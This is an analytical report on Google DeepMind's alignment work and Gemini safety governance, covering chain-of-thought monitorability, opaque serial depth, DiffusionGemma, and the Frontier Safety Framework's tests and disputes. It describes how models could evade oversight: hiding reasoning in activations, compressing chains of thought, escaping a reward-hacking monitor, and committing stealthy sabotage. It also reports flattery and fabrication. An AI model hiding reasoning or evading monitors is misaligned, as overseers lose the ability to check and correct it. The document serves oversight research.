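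Google DeepMind's study helps with the first point because Gemini 3 Flash is a commercial model. It does not settle the second, because the researchers tested Flash after midtraining and SFT and reported no RL stage afterwards. The first study makes it plausible that the traits would survive, but it examined behaviour Gemini already had, not newly added traits.

The researchers did not claim that these versions of Flash, or any model trained the same way, had reached users. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash before the team posted these studies. That model is based on Gemini 3 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May. The team could have shared early results with the people training Gemini 3.5 Flash, but nothing public shows that it did.

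### A tool for finding side effects

*Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, proposes using an AI agent to search for unexpected changes in behaviour, including the side effects that can make a safety dataset unusable. The agent chooses prompts, sends them to two models, compares the answers, and tries to confirm each difference with further prompts. It sees only the models' outputs, so it does not need their weights.

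The agent found, for example, that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons, whereas Gemini 3 Pro gave them only when the user mentioned self-harm. It also found that when asked for stories about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the hero Elias Thorne, a habit that people would be unlikely to write a test for in advance.

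When the researchers compared a model with itself, the agent reported few false differences. It was also better at finding small changes the researchers had planted than an agent with access to only one model. It was worse at working out when a change occurred than what the change was. It missed the intended difference in a version of Gemma that other researchers had trained to assume every user was a woman, although it found other apparently real differences. The agent can therefore help find unexpected damage, but a clean report does not prove that there is none.

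The team suggested using the agent to compare two candidates for release or to study the effects of a supervised fine-tuning dataset. Shah and Farquhar write that the agent has already helped several unnamed Deep Alignment projects, which is some evidence that the research has changed how the team works. They do not say whether the people who approve Gemini's releases use the agent.

### What the researchers could use

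The methods in these studies are good evidence of access, because the researchers could not have done the experiments without it. They had:

- the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, before any post-training
- a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had been through SFT but not RL
- the mixtures of examples that Google uses for Gemini's SFT
- anonymised prompts from real users
- enough computing power to train and test many versions of Flash

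The study of filters alone involved five selections of prompts, most of which required four training runs each, as well as the random mixtures and the comparison of teachers. These runs were fairly small, using 10,000 prompts or fewer. The first study required more, because the researchers put a pretrained version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of Google's larger models, through SFT with Gemini's own mixture.

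Outsiders can use Gemini's public service but cannot repeat these experiments. The *Gemini 3 Flash* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists its weights as closed. Even someone with the final weights would lack the intermediate checkpoints and the SFT data. Researchers could try the same comparisons on open models such as Olmo, but this would test only the general ideas, not the claims about Gemini.

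With this access, the team can copy parts of Gemini's training and experiment on them, but changing the mixture that Google uses for the next release still requires agreement from Gemini Safety and the post-training leads. The posts do not make clear how far the access extends. A reader asked whether the first study used exactly the same data and settings as the start of production post-training, and the post says only that the researchers used the Gemini mixture. None of the three studies involved running Gemini's full RL stage, so they do not show whether the team could do that.

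The division between the teams may be looser in practice than on paper. Conmy wrote in a comment on the team's 2024 summary that there was no sharp line between Gemini Safety's work and the alignment team's. His website now says that he works "on post-training to better align Gemini", although he still lists himself as a member of the interpretability team. Joshua Engels, who co-wrote the first two studies, works on the science of post-training and on stress tests of alignment, according to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

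Researchers with such jobs can learn what the post-training teams need and explain their findings to them directly. This should make adoption easier, which matters because, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Shah thinks putting safety work into practice is now harder than deciding what to do. But the job descriptions do not show how often the teams accept the researchers' proposals.

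### Computing power for safety research

Google does not appear to have disclosed how much computing power it gives the alignment team, either as an amount or as a share of Google DeepMind's total. Farquhar and Shah call the team's computing resources substantial in their recruitment post, but they give no figure there or in their July summary.

"Substantial" is believable, given the experiments above, but it could describe very different levels of support. A budget that seems huge to a university researcher might be a tiny part of what Google spends on training Gemini. Also, if the team's computing power doubled while the company's total grew fourfold, the researchers could run twice as many experiments with half their previous share.

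The share will matter more if AI systems begin to do much of the research. Shah expects AI systems that speed up work on new capabilities to be able to speed up alignment research by a similar amount, but he told 80,000 Hours that this holds only "as long as you're willing to spend compute on it". His optimism therefore depends partly on how much compute alignment research gets, which outsiders cannot check, and on whether executives would maintain that amount when the same computers could be improving or serving Gemini.

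Some of Google DeepMind's other safety spending is public, but it reveals little about how much computing power the company's alignment researchers have. On 10 June 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced a $10 million funding call for research on the safety of systems with many AI agents, which is separate from any budget for the company's own alignment researchers. The tools announced in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) cover every model in the Gemma 3 family and must have taken considerable resources to build, but a single project on open models is weak evidence of the team's regular access to computing power for work on Gemini.

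Staff time is also scarce, along with computing power. The researchers working on synthetic documents measured their failed midtraining attempts in weeks of staff time, and much of what they learned was about how to write and check the data. More computing power would have let them try more versions, but someone would still have had to read the examples and find their flaws.

Outside scorecards cannot easily fill the gap. AI Lab Watch relies on companies' published documents, so it can show whether a company has disclosed a figure for safety research, but not what an undisclosed figure is.

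## Keeping Gemini's written reasoning readable

When the alignment team's researchers compared versions of Gemini, they could check its chain of thought as well as its answers. Shah and Farquhar count research on preserving that access among their team's main achievements. Their impression is that this research helped persuade the field to value chains of thought, which many people had dismissed as unreliable, and that a "tentative industry consensus" followed. If they are right, the team has influenced other companies' models too. For Gemini itself, the public evidence shows that the team affected opinion and reporting, but it shows much less effect on how Google designs or trains the model.

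### Why hard tasks need written reasoning

A chain of thought can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. Shah and Farquhar recall that a couple of years ago, the prevailing opinion they heard was that this made chains of thought effectively useless. The team replied that these mismatches tend to occur on easy tasks, which the model could have answered without writing out any reasoning. Serious sabotage would probably take a lot of planning, which a model would need its chain of thought to do.

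*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases this argument on the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and information only moves up the stack. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the bottom with the rest of the text. Suppose a task has 500 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model with 50 layers can do one step per layer. The model needs ten passes, so it has to write down its progress at least nine times.

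This shows that some of the reasoning must be in the text, but not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues expect that people can, because a model learns in pretraining to use words much as people do. They warn that much more RL could weaken this tendency, since RL rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers whether or not anyone can read it. The text might also contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. And some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, especially as models learn to do more in a single forward pass.

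### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified the argument using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest sequence of calculations a model can do between two points where people can understand what it has produced. Each calculation may combine only two numbers, and calculations done in parallel count as one step. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, because the model can add two pairs at the same time and then add the totals. Adding n numbers takes about log<sub>2</sub> n steps.

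For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the researchers calculated a depth of at most

4,370 + 8 · log<sub>2</sub> T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, log<sub>2</sub> T is 15 and the depth is 4,490.

A hypothetical version of this model uses latent reasoning, meaning it reasons in activations instead of words. After each pass, it feeds its final activations back into the first layer without choosing a token. To compare the two versions, assume that both think for 1,000 passes and that nobody can interpret the activations.

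| | Ordinary transformer | Version with latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What goes back into the first layer | A written token | Activations |
| Passes between readable points | 1 | 1,000 |
| Opaque serial depth | 4,490 | About 4.5 million |

Both versions do roughly the same amount of computation in sequence, but about a thousand times more of it is hidden in the second. Thinking for twice as long doubles the second version's depth but adds at most 8 to the first version's, because T can at most double.

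The measure gives the amount of hidden reasoning a design permits, which may be far more than the model actually does. It also depends on a judgement about what people can interpret, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit they have no precise definition of that. But engineers can calculate it from a planned design before they train anything, and the researchers released a free program that does so in seconds. Google could use it to reject a design for Gemini before training. The published figures are for Gemma, and Google does not appear to have released one for Gemini.

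### A rater for readability

The alignment team also wrote instructions for a language model to grade the chain of thought itself, from 0 to 4, on legibility and coverage (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains every step that person would need to reach the answer.

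Suppose someone asks in English for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. If the model writes only that it must compute the square root of 25, it gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it skips the steps that lead to 25. A complete explanation in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

The researchers graded only correct answers to difficult questions, where the model probably needed its chain of thought. To check the rater, they damaged good chains of thought on purpose. When they encoded the text or rewrote it in an invented language, legibility fell to between 0 and 50 per cent of the maximum. When they removed important steps, coverage fell, while legibility often stayed high. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate five models, with these average scores:

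| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro graded its own reasoning here, but the scores were similar when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the rating. The choice of questions is a bigger limitation. They came from benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and science, and an agent's reasoning over several hours of work could be much harder to follow. The scores also can't show that the written reasoning produced the answer. Flash's reasoning sometimes supported one solution before Flash gave another, and the rater did not penalise this as long as the necessary steps appeared somewhere.

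Emmons and colleagues recommended running the rater before releasing a model. They advised against using it as a training target, because a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to understand. They also wrote that nobody had yet tested the rater through extensive use in post-training. So in October 2025 it was a proposed check on finished models, not an established part of Google's training.

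The team's research on legibility does seem to have affected what Google reports. Shah and Farquhar write that the legibility analysis in Gemini 3 Pro's frontier safety report draws on it, and Shah has said he wanted the section there as a public signal. Repeating the analysis for each major model could mildly constrain Google, because the company would then have to report a decline in readability or visibly drop the section. The near-perfect scores above are a useful baseline, but they are for Gemini 2.5 and don't show whether later models are as readable.

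### When training on the reasoning is safe

Developers sometimes want to reward or penalise the chain of thought directly, for instance to make it shorter and cheaper. *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* presents the team's framework for deciding when this is safe. It divides the reward into two parts:

total reward = reward for the answer + reward for the reasoning text

The two parts conflict when the model loses reward for writing something it needs to get the answer right. The researchers predict that training will then make the reasoning harder to monitor. In one of their tests, a model had to track a coin through a series of flips and was penalised for long reasoning. It began to use abbreviations, and readers could no longer tell for certain what it was reasoning about. A penalty for swearing would presumably do no harm in this task, because the model doesn't need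 to swear to track the coin. The researchers call such a reward orthogonal, and call a reward aligned if it favours text that also helps with the answer.

A developer can apply this test before training begins, so the post-training leads could use it to review proposed changes to Gemini's rewards. The researchers hope it will become the basis of an industry-wide approach. Shah and Farquhar list it among their team's research but don't say that anyone uses it for Gemini.

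A model's reasoning could become hard to read even if the company training it never rewards the reasoning text. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained three open models with rewards that depended only on the answer but contradicted the instructions, such as a higher reward for exceeding a word limit. A second model that checked the reasoning for signs of reward exploitation caught only 18 per cent of cases on average. In some runs, the chains of thought shrank to phrases such as "Output code". A rule to protect Gemini's reasoning would therefore also have to cover mistakes in the rewards for answers.

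### DiffusionGemma

In 2026 Google released DiffusionGemma, an open model that does part of its reasoning outside ordinary text. It fills a block of text with random tokens and then revises the whole block up to 48 times, so a later word can change an earlier one. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens, which people can read. For each position, it also passes on a blend of all the tokens it is considering, weighted by their probability, and people can't read these blends.

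*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) compares DiffusionGemma with the Gemma 4 model it is based on, which has a depth of at most 21,235. DiffusionGemma's depth is 608,016 (28.6 times as much) if the blends count as unreadable and 23,571 (1.1 times as much) if they count as readable. The higher figure assumes all 48 revisions, but in practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

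To decide between the two figures, the researchers removed every token with a probability below 3 per cent from the blends. The model did just as well on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so it evidently didn't need the removed tokens. More than 85 per cent of the remaining tokens matched or resembled words at or near the same position in the final text. The blends therefore seem to consist mostly of guesses about what to write, which supports the lower figure. DiffusionGemma's answers and reasoning were also about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4's, although it still writes long responses block by block, in order.

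But DiffusionGemma's final text can leave out a step the model used to produce it. The researchers asked for a number sequence with the digit 3 replaced by the word "Gold" in certain places. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then replaced it, so someone who read only the final answer would not see that digit. Engels and colleagues warn that their reassuring results depend on DiffusionGemma's particular design and training, and that a lot more RL could make a similar model much less transparent.

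A stricter definition could also change the verdict. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) counts a step as readable only if the model produces the kind of text or other media it learned to imitate in pretraining. This excludes blends of several tokens, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues would accept. Under the stricter rule, DiffusionGemma would probably score close to the higher figure. If Google ever set a limit on depth for Gemini, the choice of definition could matter more than the limit itself.

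Google had already released DiffusionGemma, which is not a Gemini model, when the study appeared. The release shows that concern about latent reasoning did not stop Google from publishing a model that uses some latent reasoning.

### Who changed the industry's view

The best support for the team's claim that it influenced the industry is a July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which presents the necessity argument in its first figure. Eleven of its 41 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Shah was one of three senior authors, with Bowen Baker of OpenAI and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic. Others have since built on the team's work. Redwood, for example, built on its work on opaque serial depth. Sheffield and colleagues also report that OpenAI's chief scientist responded to concerns about the design of its Astra model by saying that the depth of the company's current models was "within a factor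 of two of GPT-4", which suggests that OpenAI thought the public would want to know.

The team shares the credit with many others. The paper's two lead authors came from the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had argued that developers might have to accept some drawbacks and avoid putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Google DeepMind's researchers also relied on OpenAI researchers' tests to measure how easily people could monitor DiffusionGemma. The alignment team probably helped form the consensus, and its argument about hard tasks was a distinctive contribution, but nothing public shows that the consensus depended on the team.

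Agreement also doesn't guarantee that companies will act on it. Developers can accidentally grade the chain of thought during RL, and in May 2026 OpenAI published an investigation into what happens when they do. Developers also have a reason to abandon written reasoning on purpose, because a token carries far less information than the activations behind it. Engels and colleagues think language may last anyway, since models learn it so thoroughly in pretraining that replacing it would probably take a lot of further training. If so, Gemini's reasoning could stay readable for years for reasons that have little to do with the alignment team.

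### Whether Google has bound itself

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish measurements of readability and consider them when training and releasing models. For example, a company might return to an earlier checkpoint if readability declined. But the researchers also say a small loss of readability could be worth accepting for a large gain in alignment, and they caution against firm commitments to preserve chains of thought in their current form. They signed as individuals, not for their employers, so the paper does not bind Google.

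Shah and Farquhar do not claim that Google has adopted a rule requiring Gemini's reasoning to stay readable. They had good reason to mention such a rule in their list of the team's successes, so its absence suggests that none existed in July 2026. Google may have a confidential rule, but outsiders could not check whether the company followed it.

Anca Dragan is an influential supporter of keeping Gemini's reasoning readable. She signed the 2025 paper, and in 2026 she and Shah published the essay *The case for reasoning transparency*. As co-lead of post-training, she could reject a reward that made Gemini's reasoning harder to read, although there is no public example of her doing so. The alignment team is also preparing for models whose reasoning people cannot read. Shah and Farquhar call this preparation a key goal of their interpretability work, and they expect to rely on AI control next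 if chains of thought stop being useful.

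## Safety reports and release dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro

Google has published rules for severe risks, called the Frontier Safety Framework, but none about keeping Gemini's reasoning readable. The framework is the closest thing Google has to a public policy under which test results could hold back a Gemini release. How much it constrains the company depends on where Google sets the thresholds, when it runs the tests, and how much it tells outsiders. Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute over disclosure, and Gemini 3 Pro led to one over the tests and thresholds.

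### From a test result to a decision

A critical capability level describes what a model could help someone do, so no test measures it directly. For example, a model reaches the current level for cyberattacks if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google therefore tests related skills, in what it calls early warning evaluations, and sets an alert threshold somewhat below the critical level. This safety margin should give the company time to prepare before a later model reaches the critical level.

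In version 1.0 of the framework, Google DeepMind gave this margin a size. It aimed to test its models every time their effective compute grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is a single measure that combines a model's size, its training data, the computing power behind it and improvements in algorithms. If a model would reach the critical level at an effective compute of C*, the tests had to raise an alert by the time it reached

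C* / 6

Suppose C* is 600 units, so the alert comes at 100 or earlier. A model at 90 may raise no alert, but Google tests again by the time its successor reaches 540, six times as much and still below 600. The margin fails if Google tests late or if the tests miss a skill that matters. Nobody knows C* in advance, so the test designers could aim for a factor of six but could not check whether they had achieved it.

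Later versions give no number. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says only that it sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than critical levels, and that it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up.

When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google investigates but does not automatically delay the release. Its experts, with outside help if needed, estimate how close the model is to the critical level and write a response plan. Most plans add safeguards, such as better protection for the weights, more safety training, or monitoring of users. But if the experts decide the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the plan can raise the alert threshold instead.

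The rules are stricter if a model reaches a critical level, or if Google cannot rule out that it has. Staff must then write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google may not release the model until the "appropriate governance function" accepts the safety case. For misuse, this condition applies only to releases outside the company, so Google can continue to develop the model and use it internally.

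When Google judges the remaining risk of misuse, it may also consider what other companies have released. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can count the extra risk from its own model as low. That is reasonable for a single decision, because an attacker could use the rival's model instead. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all.

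### Four versions of the framework

| Version | Date | When Google tests | Main condition for a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | After each sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, as an aim | Suitable safeguards for any model at a critical level |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Regularly, for its most powerful models | A governance body accepts a safety case before "general availability", if the model has reached a critical level for misuse |
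| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | For the first external release, and again after meaningful gains in ability | Reviewers accept a safety case before any external release of a model at a critical level for misuse |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Before the first external release, and again if new abilities could undermine the earlier decision | A governance function accepts the remaining risk, with a safety case at critical levels |

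The alignment team's part is clearest in version 1.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind lists Shah and Farquhar among the eight people who developed it. Their manager, Anca Dragan, announced it with her colleagues King and Dafoe in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (2024). Version 1.0 set seven critical capability levels, covering autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research, and left misaligned AI for a future version.

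An early critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. Shah told 80,000 Hours that people had complained because the framework never used the word "commit". He thought its cautious language more accurately described what Google was going to do.

Shah and Farquhar consider version 2.0 the most notable update. It explained more clearly which safeguards each level required, and they say it made Google the first company to include a section on misalignment in such a framework. Shah was one of its five main developers. In the misalignment section, Google DeepMind described two levels of ability. At the first, a model can understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control. The remedy was to have an automated monitor read the model's chain of thought. At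 the second, monitoring is no longer enough, and Google had no remedy beyond further research.

Version 2.0 was weaker in other respects. In 2024 Google wrote that if safeguards were not ready in time, it "would" put deployment or development on hold or take other measures. In 2025 it wrote that a response plan "may" involve a hold, and that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Version 3.1 contains neither statement. Its rule that external releases wait for approval is firmer, but it doesn't mention pausing development.

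Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework and stated the conditions under which it would accept most risks. It set no such conditions for misalignment, where it described the levels as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro two months later, a bad result on the alignment team's own tests would therefore have triggered no rule about release.

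That changed in April 2026, when version 3.1 introduced tracked capability levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. One covers stealth and situational awareness in almost the same words as the first misalignment level of 2025. If a model reaches that level, Google must periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive uses inside the company. A governance function must accept that risk before an external release or a high-risk internal one. Misalignment therefore now has a formal place in launch decisions, although Shah and Farquhar note that tracked levels carry lighter governance obligations than critical ones.

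Version 3.1 also loosened the rule for reassessing updated models. Under version 3.0, a meaningful gain in ability was enough to require a new assessment. Google now requires one only if it also believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The new governance section is a single paragraph and names none of the three councils that appeared in version 2.0, so it is harder than before to tell who has to give approval.

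Shah and Farquhar describe what versions 3.0 and 3.1 added but don't say which changes their team proposed. The alignment team probably had less influence on these versions than on the first, because so many other teams are now involved.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, when version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework was in force. On 9 April, Fortune reported that the model still had no model card, which critics thought broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit in 2024.

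The card was public by 9 May, when Google DeepMind updated its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). In that version, Google said it would publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. The report was out by 1 August, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) referred readers to it. The public therefore used the model for more than a week without a card and for more than five weeks without the technical report.

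The 60 British lawmakers who later signed PauseAI's open letter accused Google of breaking its safety commitments. Google had said in April that the tests were complete and the model card was coming. That does not settle the complaint, because the critics wanted to see the evidence when the model came out.

It is harder to show that Google broke its own framework. In version 2.0, Google did not promise a public report for every model, only that it aimed to inform governments if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. It required a safety case only for models at a critical level, and only before general availability, which it defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions. Google still called Gemini 2.5 Pro a preview in May.

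The critics' case therefore rests on what Google promised governments. Their case also exposed a weakness in the framework, because a widely available preview may do as much harm as a finished product. Version 3.0 dropped the reference to general availability and applied the review to external releases in general. Under version 3.1, Google can exempt a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, from the full assessment if the governance function agrees. Both versions improve on the rules of early 2025, but neither requires Google to publish a model card or a safety report on launch day.

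There is no public evidence that the alignment team caused the delay in publication or tried to prevent it. Shah trusted Google because documents such as the framework were carefully worded. That reason does not cover the disputed promises, which Google made at meetings with governments, where it had more reason to agree to what other companies were signing.

Several months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gave the fullest account of the thresholds these models had reached. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version for difficult problems, both crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but Google concluded that neither had reached the critical level. Deep Think also crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at first Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level.

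Google's policy in such cases is to label the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (critical capability level) and add safeguards accordingly. Google later concluded from further analysis that Deep Think had not reached the level, but it kept safeguards in place for both kinds of risk. This is the best example of the framework working as its developers intended, since Google had to act on a danger it had not confirmed. But Google did the later analysis itself and published only the conclusion. It did not report that an alert had delayed either model.

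### What the tests of Gemini 3 Pro found

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* records that it ranked first among the 147 models on Epoch's index at the time. The model's frontier safety report came out the same month.

| Risk | Main result | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accurate and sometimes usable information, but generally too familiar or incomplete to help attackers with low to medium resources much | Not reached | Not reached |
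| Cyberattacks | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the older set, and none of 13 in the newer set from start to finish | Reached | Not reached |
| Harmful manipulation | More effective than methods without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models | Not reached | Not reached |
| AI research | Better than the Gemini 2.5 models, but well below the threshold overall | Not reached | Not reached |
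| Misalignment (exploratory) | Solved 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth | None given | Not reached |

Google judged the model acceptable to release because it had reached no critical level. The alignment team supplied the tests in the last row, which measure whether a model is able to commit sabotage without being caught. Among these, the report mentions five stealth tests but gives a score out of four.

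To assess weapons risks, Google had Gemini 3 Pro answer multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry, as well as open-ended questions. Experts checked the open-ended answers for anything that would help an attacker. Other experts worked through detailed attack scenarios and compared the model's help with what they could find on the web; it mostly saved them time. Outside testers agreed that it could save time for people with technical training, but found that it gave others little help and sometimes made them do worse. On nuclear and radiological risks, outside testers rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

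Most of this testing, including the most thorough tests, used an earlier version of the model that Google did not release. Google measured the final version's general abilities, found no material change, and ran a limited set of extra weapons tests as a precaution. The external testers did not examine the final version. Relying on the earlier tests was a sensible way to save time if the two versions were alike.

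Google had to judge from test scores how much harm Gemini could do in cyberattacks. Its researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, and asked experts what each stage had cost and how much of it AI could automate. They used these estimates to interpret Gemini's results on challenges that would test an experienced professional. Gemini solved 11 of 12, which justified an alert. Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level, but does not show the calculation behind that conclusion.

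### Mowshowitz's criticisms and Shah's answers

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, complained in a long review, *Gemini 3*, that the report repeatedly "hides the football", withholding key information or making it hard to understand. He did not think Gemini 3 Pro posed a severe risk, but he worried that it was too strongly geared toward satisfying its training objectives, which made it prone to fabrication and flattery. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether readers could check Google's conclusion. Wiblin put several of the criticisms to Shah two and a half weeks after the launch.

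One concerned a cyber challenge where Gemini had found an unintended shortcut. Shah said Google had counted the result as a success, which made the model look more dangerous. Experts had also judged that Gemini could probably have solved the challenge the intended way. Shah's answer is convincing if only one challenge was affected, because removing it would have changed the score from 11 of 12 to 10 of 11.

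Shah had a weaker answer to what he remembered as Mowshowitz's bigger objection, that Google had not reported numerical results for a second cyber test even though it had been important in ruling out the critical level. Shah said the test was robust enough for that decision but still being developed. If Google published the details, he said, it would have to explain in the next report how the test had changed and why the scores were no longer comparable.

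The report does give one number for a second set of challenges: Gemini solved none of the 13 from start to finish. Shah may have meant other results from that set, or a different test. If he meant that set, the missing information would include how far Gemini got in each challenge. This matters a great deal because a model that completes nine of ten steps in every challenge gets the same zero as a model that can't begin any of them.

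Wiblin remarked that it seemed convenient for a test to be good enough to clear a model but not good enough to publish. Shah replied that a useful account would need at least the detail and rigour of an academic paper, which takes much longer to prepare. Yet elsewhere in the same report, Google explained in a single footnote that it had retired its other cyber evaluations because they added little information. It could also have described the new test briefly and warned that it might change.

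Another criticism was that Google seemed to raise the bar for danger as its models improved. The assessment of weapons risks is the clearest example. Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold, but Gemini 3 Pro did not, although it scored significantly higher on one of the biology benchmarks and about the same on a test of virology. Between the two assessments, Google had changed the definition of the critical level:

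- **Version 2.0:** the model gives significant help to an attacker with few resources, which substantially increases the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties.
- **Version 3.0:** the model gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help, in scenarios that Google has chosen, to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

The new definition is stricter in that it includes better-resourced attackers, but it measures expected harm instead of ability. Suppose 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model doubles the number who can plan the work correctly from 5 to 10. If only one in a thousand of those planners still has the laboratory skill to succeed, the expected number of attacks rises from 0.005 to 0.01 a year. Doubling the attackers' ability might well count under the old definition, but whether it counts under the new one depends on how deadly an attack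 would be. If an attack killed a million people, the increase would be 5,000 expected deaths a year, which is surely severe, but if it killed 100, the increase would be half a death a year.

Shah said that Google had improved its tests and its understanding of the threat after seeing what Gemini 2.5 could do. He admitted that outsiders can't easily distinguish such improvements from moving the goalposts. His explanation is plausible, because the ultimate concern is expected harm, which an increase in ability can overstate. But Google adopted the new definition about seven weeks after publishing Deep Think's model card, and the new method relies more on estimates that only Google can inspect. Google could have removed much of the suspicion by also reporting how Gemini 3 Pro did against the old threshold. In version 3.1, Google restored a lower warning level for these weapons by adding a tracked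 level for attacks that would cause significant but not severe harm.

Mowshowitz also questioned how the report presented the results on manipulation. Shah said another team had done that work and had probably just chosen the graph it thought most important. He expected the team to publish a paper with more detail, probably in 2026. Shah and Farquhar list such a paper among the research behind the assessment.

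### What a safety report is for

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas about what these reports should do. Shah values the reports as formal determinations, but thinks papers are a better place for test details because other researchers can build on papers. When policy specialists told him they valued the details in Google's reports, he would ask whether they had read the paper on the same tests. Usually they had never heard of it.

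Wiblin said that critics like Mowshowitz want the reports to hold companies accountable, so that if a model became dangerous, Google would have to publish results that showed it. The critics mostly accept that current models are safe enough to sell, but they expect that to change. A company's openness now is some of the only evidence they have about how it will behave later.

Shah rejected this reasoning. He was happy for people to judge Google on work that affects safety, such as testing for dangerous abilities, reporting the results to governments, and planning for future risks. He would refuse requests to spend resources merely to show that the company cares. He argued that such requests reward companies for looking good. A company could boast of spending 1,000 hours testing a model even if it had ignored everything the testers found. He also doubted that readers learn much from a score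 alone.

Shah is right that a score such as 11 of 12 means little to someone who does not know the challenges, but this is a reason to publish more explanation. The public also cannot see most of the work he wants Google judged on, including what it tells governments, and the auditors he prefers do not yet have the access he describes. Until they do, a detailed report helps safety directly, because experts outside the company can find mistakes in it.

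Google disclosed less about its next major model. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) introduced what was then the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. Google ran the framework's tests on it, but in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* Mowshowitz complained that the company gave only a quick summary of the results. Google reported no new alerts and said the model had improved at AI research and on the misalignment tests but was too inconsistent to be a concern. A shorter account is easier to defend for an update than for a new model, but readers would especially want to see the numbers for the misalignment tests, since the model had improved on them.

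### Whether dangerous-capability tests must come before release

Shah thinks it is a mistake to require tests for dangerous capabilities before every release. Launch schedules are short, so such a rule favours quick tests. He admitted that Google could probably test better with more time.

His view that AI improves fairly smoothly implies that Google loses little by testing at other times. If last month's model was below the alert threshold, and the threshold is far enough below the real danger, then this month's model is very unlikely to be dangerous. The argument depends on the inequality

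gain in ability since the last test < safety margin

Shah said Google had taken this approach since the first version of the framework. Version 1.0 fits his description, because it tied tests to effective compute and months of fine-tuning rather than to launch dates. But version 3.1 requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. On this point, Google's written policy is now stricter than Shah, the head of its alignment team, thought necessary. The rules for updated models still follow his approach, since they let Google rely on an earlier assessment unless it sees a relevant gain.

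His argument fails where a model has already crossed the alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro had done so for cyberattacks in 2025, so nobody could infer from its results that Gemini 3 Pro would be below the critical level. Google needed evidence about the new model and got some by running the newer set of challenges. For AI research, Gemini 3 Pro was still well below the threshold in November 2025, and an assessment from a month earlier would have been almost as good.

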